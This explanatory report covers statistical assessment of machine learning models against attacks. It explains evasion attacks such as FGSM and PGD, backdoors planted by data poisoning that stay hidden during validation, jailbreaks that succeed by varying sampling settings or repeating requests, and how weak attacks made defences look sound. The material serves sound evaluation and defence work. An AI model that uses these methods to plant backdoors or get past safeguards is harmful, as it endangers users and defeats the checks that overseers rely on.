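# Statistical assessment of machine learning models against adversarial attacks and data poisoning

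## Attacks on inputs, attacks on training data, and the statistics of testing for them

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that turn an input into an output, until the outputs fit the examples. The finished model receives new inputs and returns labels, text or actions. An adversary can interfere by tampering with the training examples or by crafting the new inputs. Statistical assessment means running a finite number of tests for such interference, drawing a claim about the model from the results, and stating the probability that this procedure leads to a wrong claim. Quality control and clinical trials use the same mathematics, but it is difficult to apply to adversaries, mainly because they cause failures deliberately, whereas manufacturing faults and side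 effects arise without anyone trying to cause them.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out a common terminology for attacks. It lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks among the most widely studied. Evasion and poisoning change what a model does, whereas privacy attacks extract information from it.

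An evasion attack alters the input of a finished model to produce a wrong or forbidden output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap recipe for images. A cost function J measures how far the model's output lies from the correct label y. The attacker computes how J changes with each pixel of the image x, keeps only the sign of that change, and moves every pixel by a small step ε in the direction that makes the cost grow:

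x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the weights. Against GoogLeNet, an image classifier, a step of 0.007 was enough, which is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. The picture was of a panda, and the network labelled the altered copy a gibbon, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. To a human viewer the two pictures look the same.

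In data poisoning, the attacker plants or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated such an attack by inserting false medical information into a popular training dataset for language models. Even a small amount of it produced models that could endanger patients.

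A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and poisoning is one way to install it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained traffic-sign detectors on US road images, some of which they had altered by adding a sticker the size of a Post-it note and changing the label. They trained three detectors, one each for stickers showing a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The detectors classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained only on unaltered images. The researchers then put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the backdoored model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

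The clean-image figures matter most to an assessor. Gu and colleagues assume a customer who outsources training and accepts the model if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some target. A cruder poisoning attack would fail that check. They cite earlier work in which an attacker with 10% of the training data made a model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time, and note that a validation set would reveal the poor performance. A backdoored model passes because the validation set contains no images with stickers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, also describes backdoors as dormant during normal testing.

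### What a test can establish

Researchers assess a model's resistance to attack by attacking it, proving properties of it, or sampling its behaviour. These approaches establish different things, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) groups the methods accordingly.

For a given image, let r be the size of the smallest change that makes the model mislabel it. An attack that succeeds with a change of size 0.05 proves that r is at most 0.05. An attack that fails proves very little, since a better one may succeed. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change smaller than a given size, say 0.01, can alter the prediction, so r is at least 0.01. Together, these results place r between 0.01 and 0.05, and narrowing that range requires a stronger attack or a tighter proof.

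Random sampling estimates a failure rate rather than r. The assessor chooses a distribution of inputs, draws from it, and counts failures. The count is used to estimate the probability of failure under that distribution, which is called the estimand. If the inputs are randomly perturbed copies of an original, the complement of this probability is called probabilistic robustness. Sampling takes little compute and needs no access to the weights, and its result holds for the distribution the assessor chose.

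### False alarms, misses and confidence intervals

Some assessments, such as a scan for backdoors, give a yes-or-no answer. A detector's false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a clean model or input, and its miss rate is the probability that it passes a backdoored one. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so changing the threshold to reduce misses increases false alarms. The probability that a flag is correct also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 carry a backdoor, and a detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%. It will flag about 9 of the backdoored models and about 50 clean ones, so roughly five flags in six are wrong.

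These rates are estimated from a limited number of trials, and a confidence interval expresses the resulting uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the standard interpretation of a 95% interval, which is that under repeated sampling, 95% of the intervals computed this way will contain the true value. The standards body ASTM (2013) adds that any particular computed interval either contains the true value or does not, and that the 95% describes how often the procedure produces intervals that contain it over the long run.

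The textbook 95% interval for a proportion is p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate in n tests. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many observations are approximately normal, and it is unreliable when failures are rare. With 2 failures in 100 tests, it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%. With no failures, it shrinks to a single point at zero, even though 100 clean tests don't prove that the model never fails. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 tests.

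The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids the approximation by working directly with the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures in n independent tests with the same failure rate p. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, describes it as the set of all rates that a test would not reject. After X failures, and with α as the permitted error probability, its limits solve two equations:

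- the upper limit is the p at which X or fewer failures would have probability α/2;
- the lower limit is the p at which X or more failures would have probability α/2.

For 2 failures in 100 tests and α = 0.05, the interval is 0.24% to 7.0%. It is "exact" in the sense that its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true failure rate. Thulin shows that it is wider on average than the best approximate intervals by about 1/n, or a third of a percentage point at 300 tests.

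Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too conservative and recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a more reliable normal approximation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) supports them on average performance. For pass/fail scores, nominal 95% Wilson intervals contained the true value 95.3% of the time, against 83.7% for the common t-interval, but the lowest coverage it records for Wilson is 90.8%. That shortfall is harmless when comparing two models on a benchmark. An assessor who signs a statement with a 5% error rate has better reason to use the exact method, which keeps the error rate within 5% even in the worst case, and Thulin notes that some regulators require it.

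### When no test fails

Security tests often end with no failures at all, and then the exact limit has a simple form. If the true failure rate is p, a single test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes such a clean record improbable. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which its probability has dropped to exactly 5%:

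(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, the bound is close to 3/n when n is above about 30. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators expect companies to apply it to side effects that never occurred in a trial.

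Turning the formula round gives the number of clean tests that a claim requires.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests at 95% confidence | Clean tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

The same arithmetic limits what a trial can show about a detector. A backdoor scanner that catches all 20 backdoored models in a trial could still have a miss rate as high as 13.9%.

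The figures are for a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% on the risk of understating the failure rate. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n, and falls below 1% only after 368 clean tests. An assessor who sees one failure needs 473 tests, including the failed one, to support the claim that 299 clean tests would have supported. The test plan has to allow for these extra tests from the start, because an assessor who keeps adding tests until the bound looks good no longer has a 5% error rate.

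The tests must also be independent, and 299 rewordings of one question are closer to a single test than to 299. Failures must be detected, too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were in any report of zero events. If the judging procedure catches only 80% of real failures, a 1% upper bound on the observed failure rate becomes 1.25% for the actual rate.

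### Why the bound does not cover an attacker

All of this concerns the probability of failure on inputs drawn from the assessor's distribution. An attacker instead searches for an input that causes a failure, then uses it as often as they like.

In an early experiment, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared random noise with small changes crafted to cause errors on images of handwritten digits. For one small network, crafted changes with an average size of 0.058 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) caused errors on every image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused none, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images. Testing this network only with noise of size 0.1 would therefore have missed its vulnerability to an attacker.

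Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the harmful direction moves the output by εmn. Random shifts mostly cancel. Their expected effect is zero, and if the weights are similar in size, their typical effect is about εm√n, which is smaller by a factor of √n. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface between one label and another, is not too sharply curved. Random noise has to be on the order of √d times larger than the smallest change that flips a prediction, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a digit image of 784 pixels √d is 28, and for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels it is about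 390. For linear classifiers, an attacker who can search only a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs about ten times the smallest change, much less than random noise needs.

Adversarial inputs occupy regions rather than isolated points. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) added noise to images that already fooled a network and found that undoing the error took far more noise than the attack had needed to cause it. Even so, a random step from an ordinary image seldom leads into one of these regions.

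The mismatch is more extreme with backdoors. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads) and misbehaves whenever its input contains three particular tokens in a row. A random draw of three tokens matches the trigger with probability 1/50,000³, or 8 in 10¹⁵. An assessor who sent a million random prompts of 1,000 tokens each would have about one chance in 125,000 of including the trigger even once. A 95% chance would require about 370 trillion three-token draws. Using realistic prompts instead hardly helps, because the attacker can choose a sequence that ordinary text never contains.

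Suppose the assessor runs 3 million three-token tests, sees no failure, and reports with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. If the trigger is the model's only fault, the report is correct, but the attacker still succeeds every time he types the trigger.

A bound from random testing also applies to an attacker whose choices are limited. Let D(x) be the probability that the assessor's procedure draws input x, and A(x) the probability that the attacker submits it. If A(x) is never more than K times D(x), the attacker's success rate is at most K times the failure rate under D. For example, an attacker who can only make certain ordinary requests up to five times as frequent as usual has K = 5. If 2,995 random tests produce no failures, the bound on the failure rate is 0.1% under D and 0.5% for this attacker. For the three-token trigger, K is 1.25 × 10¹⁴, and no feasible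 number of tests without a failure gives a bound below 100%.

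## Defining and measuring an attack success rate

Testing a model on a sample of ordinary inputs reveals little about how it will perform against an attacker who searches for inputs that make it fail, so the test has to include such a search. The assessor runs a stated attack procedure against the model for a sample of attack goals and reports the attack success rate, which is the share of those goals that the procedure achieves. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* what an attack success rate measures and when two rates are comparable. Their main example is jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a harmful request, or changes a language model's settings, so that the model complies when it should refuse.

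### What the rate estimates

Suppose one jailbreak achieves 65% of its goals in an experiment and another achieves 40%. Those figures describe the experiment. Calling the first jailbreak better is a claim about requests that nobody has tried yet, just as survival rates of 65% and 40% in a drug trial matter for what they imply about future patients. The observed rate is an estimate, and Chouldechova and colleagues call its estimand the attack success probability, α. They define it through a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

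- a success criterion s, which equals 1 if a response to a request counts as undesirable behaviour and 0 if not;
- a goal distribution, the population of harmful requests that the tested requests represent;
- the conditions, meaning what the attacker knows, may change and may spend, and how the attacker constructs the attack.

An aggregation rule completes the definition by fixing how several attempts at one goal combine into a single success or failure. For one attempt with an unmodified request,

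α = P( s(L(P), P) = 1 ),

where P is a random request from the goal distribution and L(P) is the system's response.

In practice the assessor has a finite list of requests instead of the whole distribution, and a judge (a person, a keyword rule or another language model) instead of the ideal criterion. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of two rates is sound if it has both conceptual coherence, meaning that it makes sense to compare the two estimands, and measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would lack conceptual coherence however many patients it enrolled. A confidence interval would not reveal the problem, because it accounts only for sampling error.

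### Goals and the success criterion

The requests used to test a model can fail to represent the harm they are meant to cover. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models, using 160 requests intended to violate the usage policies of major AI providers. Even without a jailbreak, attack success rates ranged from 31% to 52% across the models, and some categories reached 80% to 94%. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests, they found that many were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two did not violate it. The jailbreaks' success rate of over 80% in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is therefore poor evidence of a security weakness.

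Ranking risk areas by success rate is unreliable for the same reason. If the people who wrote the list chose mild requests about adult content and extreme ones about hate speech, the rates reflect that choice. The ranking is more informative when each area's requests are a sample of what users send, because it then shows which kind of harmful request the deployed system grants more often.

The threat model must also state whether the attacker may tune the attack on the requests used for scoring. Suppose 50 jailbreak templates each have a true success probability of 20%, and an assessor tries all of them on 100 requests. If the templates' results are independent, the best one will score about 29% by luck. Testing that template again on new requests removes this bias. The result still applies only to the attacks tested, and a stronger attack may succeed more often.

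### Counting attempts

An attack success rate is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that work, so it depends on how many attempts each goal gets. For example, if there are 100 requests, and template A always works on requests 1 to 40 while template B always works on requests 31 to 60, a single attempt with a randomly chosen template succeeds 35% of the time. The better template, A, achieves 40% of the goals, and an attacker who may try both achieves 60%. Published studies have called all three of these quantities the attack success rate.

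If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 392 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

Huang and colleagues reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 89% against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established attack called GCG. GCG searches for text to append to a request, and the researchers scored one response per request. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the model samples its words. For each request, the researchers collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues, who examined this comparison, suggest that a fairer one would also give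 GCG 392 attempts, using different texts from its search.

They then ran an experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. For the same 100 harmful requests, from the MaliciousInstruct dataset, they collected 49 responses to each request at each of the 49 settings from the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

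These results are compatible because very different distributions can have the same average. A single-response rate of 20% could mean that 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case 49 attempts at each request still achieve only 20% of the goals. It could also mean that every request succeeds 20% of the time, in which case 49 attempts achieve practically all the goals. In the experiment, higher temperatures lowered the success probability of many requests but raised that of others from practically zero to a small positive value, and repeated attempts then made at least one success much more likely for those requests.

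The formula therefore applies to each request separately, and putting the average p into it overstates the result whenever requests differ. An assessor with n responses to a request, of which c succeeded, can estimate the success probability for k attempts (k ≤ n) as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that k responses picked at random from the n include a success. With 2 successes in 49 responses, the estimate for ten attempts is 37%. The assessor then averages these estimates over all requests. Extrapolating from dozens of attempts to thousands requires further assumptions.

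A new jailbreak should also have to beat the success rate achieved by repeating the unmodified request. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests used by Chu and colleagues and sent each one, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had a reported rate of 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they provide little evidence that most of these jailbreaks did better than asking repeatedly.

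### Errors by the judge

A judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it flags, or one minus its miss rate, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it passes, or one minus its false-alarm rate. If the true attack success probability is α, the expected observed rate is

observed = sensitivity × α + (1 − specificity) × (1 − α).

Two systems with the same α can therefore receive different scores. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which α is 50% for both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected rates are 60% and 46%. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% on the first system, and 76% and 84% on the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference.

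Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how common such disagreements are in Garak, an open-source scanner that sends attack prompts to a language model and reports success rates. They ran 25 of its attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 prompt–response pairs. Most of Garak's built-in judges are rules that look for particular words or patterns. The researchers rescored the same responses with a language model, Grok-4.1, so any difference came from the judge alone. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories. In six categories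 they disagreed on more than half of the responses, and in one of those they disagreed on 97%.

To find out which judge was better, Erez and colleagues used a third, GPT-5.2, instructed to check each response in several steps. Over the 22 unstable categories, the built-in judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 89%, though the built-in judges did better in four categories. The researchers also estimated that the choice of judge could shift a reported success rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction in the worst case, where all of a judge's errors point the same way.

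GPT-5.2, the reference judge, matched human labels on 93% of a sample of 200 responses, with 10 false alarms and 4 misses. The study's first author was the only labeller. The 7% error rate could explain at most 14 points of the 17-point gap between the judges, so Grok-4.1 is probably more accurate overall, though Grok-4.1's own figure of 89% is less certain. Replacing every built-in judge added $5.25 to the cost of a scan, whereas replacing only the worst few raised agreement from 72% to 81.9% for $0.15.

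*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with people and finds that they often disagree. The researchers attacked four open-weight models, used one judge to find apparent successes, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. People labelled only 1,437 as harmful, even though the labelling rules counted partial compliance and unworkable instructions as harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. One popular judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. For another judge, the probability of scoring a harmful output above a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across several attacks, where guessing would give 0.5.

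The labelled set contains only outputs that one judge had already flagged as successful attacks. It leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so these figures do not show that judges guess on every response. It also leaves out any real successes the first judge missed, so it can't show how many there were. Still, studies count flagged outputs as successes, so the low share of real harm among them is a serious problem for published rates.

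False alarms by the judge are most serious for attacks with many attempts, because they accumulate by the same formula as successes. Suppose a model never complies with a harmful request, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If the errors are independent, 392 attempts per request will produce a reported success rate of about 98%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined an attack called Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged outputs that were actually harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

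### Correcting the observed rate

If the assessor knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, solving the equation for α gives the corrected rate:

α = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. With an observed rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it gives 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 59 would be real successes, and the judge would flag 53 of them. It would also flag 47 of the 941 failures, so nearly half of the 100 reported successes would be false alarms.

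Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, from a calibration set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

Var = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + α² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate in n tests, q₀ is the specificity estimated from m₀ real failures, and q₁ is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ real successes. The recommended interval adds a few artificial successes and failures to each count to make it more reliable for small samples.

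Suppose the 10% above came from 1,000 independent tests. Ignoring judge error, the 95% interval is about 8% to 12%, which excludes the corrected rate of 5.9%. With 100 successes and 100 failures labelled by humans for calibration, Lee and colleagues' interval runs from 0 to 10.4%. Labelling 1,000 failures instead of 100 narrows it to between 3.3% and 8.8%. When real successes are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so labelling more failures helps most. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten responses of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

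The correction breaks down in several situations:

- **The observed rate is below the false-alarm rate.** The formula then returns a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a classifier with a specificity of 96.8%, sets the estimate to zero whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%.
- **The judge flags nothing.** *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. No correction can recover defects from an observed rate of zero.
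- **The judge is close to guessing.** With a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 50%, the denominator is 0.05, and an error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply in such cases.
- **The calibration comes from a different system or attack.** Lee and colleagues show that the estimator tolerates a calibration set with a different share of successes, but it does require the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that they often don't, which is a reason to calibrate separately for each system and attack.

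The error rates must also refer to the same unit as the observed rate. If a goal counts as achieved when the judge flags any of 392 responses, the relevant specificity is for judging the whole set of 392. A specificity of 99% per response becomes 0.99³⁹², or about 2%, for the set, so the denominator can be no larger than 0.02. The assessor then needs people to check the flagged responses.

### Repeated responses and related requests

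Repeated responses to one request are not independent tests. A model that complied with a request once is more likely to comply with it again than with a random request from the list. Consider 100 requests with 49 responses each, where 20 requests always succeed and the others never do. Treating all 4,900 responses as independent gives the success rate a standard error of 0.57 percentage points. Only the 100 requests are independent, so the correct standard error is 4 points, seven times as large.

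Real data usually lie between these extremes. If m responses to the same request have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. For 49 responses and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 25, so 4,900 responses (49 to each of 100 requests) give an average only as precise as one from 196 independent responses.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which estimates the dependence from the data:

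SE = (1/n) · √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² ),

where s_ic is the score of response i in cluster c, s̄ is the overall average and n is the total number of responses. The inner sum adds up the deviations within a cluster before squaring, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other. When all requests have the same number of responses, an almost identical result comes from averaging the scores for each request and computing an ordinary standard error from those averages. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses a bootstrap instead: it repeatedly draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, and measures how much the average varies.

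Requests can also form clusters if they share a template or a source text. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times as large as the ordinary one. An assessor who generates 1,000 requests from eight templates should treat the templates as the clusters, which leaves only eight. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that evaluations often have only 2 to 10 sources, and that with so few, clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap both underestimate the uncertainty. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage across sample sizes.

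The uncertainty in an attack success rate should include the variation between requests if the claim is about how the model will withstand future attackers, but not if it is only about the requests tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In the all-or-nothing example, the success rate for those 100 requests is exactly 20%, while the rate for the population they came from could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%.

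Collecting more responses per request reduces only part of the variance. Let V be the variance of the success probability between requests, and W the average variance between responses to the same request. With n requests and K responses to each, the variance of the average is (V + W/K)/n. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Using four responses per request instead of one halves the variance, but no number of responses per request reduces it by more than two thirds. For a fixed total number of responses, new requests reduce the variance more than repeated ones. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since that changes the behaviour under test.

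The choice of judge adds uncertainty that extra requests do not reduce. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) scored 141 responses from a safety benchmark with three language-model judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. In the safety test and a second application, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Using three judges and three prompt wordings reduced the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of the original design. Messing notes that this analysis measures how consistent judges are with each other rather than whether they are correct. Averaging does not remove errors that judges share, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports several types of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously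 and were wrong.

A bootstrap can account for both clustering and judge error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses one with 10,000 rounds. Each round resamples the clusters, draws new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions based on the calibration counts, and applies the correction for judge error. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

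### Telling two systems apart

Showing that one system is safer than another takes more requests than most test sets contain. Miller gives the number needed as

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

In this formula, α is the permitted false-positive rate rather than the attack success probability, β is the probability of missing a real difference, and δ is the difference to detect. The z values are the corresponding quantiles of the standard normal distribution. With the usual α = 5% and β = 20%, the first factor is 7.85. ω² is the variance across requests of the difference in success probability between systems A and B, and σ² and K are each system's response variance and number of responses per request. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions if there is no response noise, and about 3,900 with one pass/fail response per question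 and evenly spread difficulty.

The table applies the same reasoning to attack success rates, with one attempt per request and a perfect judge. The last column assumes that both systems face the same requests and that their results have a correlation of 0.5.

| True success rates | Requests per system, separate sets | Requests, same set for both |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 291 | 147 |
| 20% and 15% | 903 | 455 |
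| 10% and 5% | 432 | 227 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,316 | 1,223 |

Testing both systems on the same requests helps because the analysis can compare them request by request, which cancels out the effect of a request being easy or hard for both. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. When each model's results are analysed separately, with one answer per question, two models must differ by about 11 points for the result to be significant. Analysing the differences question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that in paired comparisons, the noise between answers to the same question usually exceeds the noise between questions. Attack tests may differ because many requests have a success probability near zero, so an assessor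 should measure both kinds of noise in a pilot.

An imperfect judge further increases the number of requests needed. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on both systems, true attack success rates of 10% and 5% become expected observed rates of 13.5% and 9.25%. The gap shrinks from 5 to 4.25 percentage points and the variance grows, so a comparison using separate sets of requests needs 873 requests per system instead of 432. If the judge's error rates differ between the systems, they can create a false difference, which more requests would make look more certain.

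When a scanner reports many categories, the risk of a false positive also grows. If two systems are equally secure and an assessor compares them in 25 independent categories at the 5% level, the probability of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. *evalci* applies Holm's procedure to all the comparisons together, which keeps that probability to at most 5% by requiring stronger evidence for a significant difference.

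## Checking that the attack used in the test was strong enough

Improving the judge or testing more requests does not show whether a stronger attack would have succeeded where the tested one failed. This problem is best documented for image classifiers, where weak attacks repeatedly made ineffective defences look sound.

Results for image classifiers usually take the form of robust accuracy, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define as the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers attack each image and count the ones on which the attack fails. Since a failed attack proves little, the measured figure is only an upper limit on the true one. If R is the true robust accuracy and m is the share of vulnerable images on which the attack fails,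 the test estimates

R + m(1 − R).

For example, if R is 10% and the attack misses 40% of the vulnerable images, the expected result is 46%. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 47%. With a million images, the interval would be ten times narrower but still centred near 46%. The upper end remains a valid limit on R, but the lower end gives no information about R.

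### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks on image classifiers repeat the single step described by Goodfellow and colleagues many times. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD):

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xᵢ, y)) ).

Each iteration takes one such step of size α, and the projection Proj then returns any pixel that has moved further than the perturbation budget ε to within ε of its original value. This search works only if the gradient points towards an error. Gradient masking prevents this, so the attack fails even though there are errors within the budget.

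Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine uncertified defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were said to be robust against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some of these contained operations with no usable gradient, so the researchers used smooth approximations of those operations to compute one. Others made random changes to the input or the network, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. In a third group, the gradient vanished or exploded in a long chain of computations. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

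One of the broken defences resized and padded each image at random. Its developers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack that covered more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy to zero. Thermometer encoding, another defence, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, which trains a model to classify attacked images correctly, and reported 80% robust accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, lower than the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone.

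An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that nearly all developers of new defences ran one by 2020, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they studied. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

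One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient is valid only in a very small region. The developers ran attacks of 20 to 40 steps, without restarts from different points, and reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues first tried PGD with 400 steps, which seemed to find errors only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, and the robust accuracy fell to 0.16%.

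Tramèr and colleagues also tested a detector that adds random noise to an input and flags it if the model's class scores shift too much. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr's team searched for altered images whose scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class and stayed stable under noise. All of these images fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of them.

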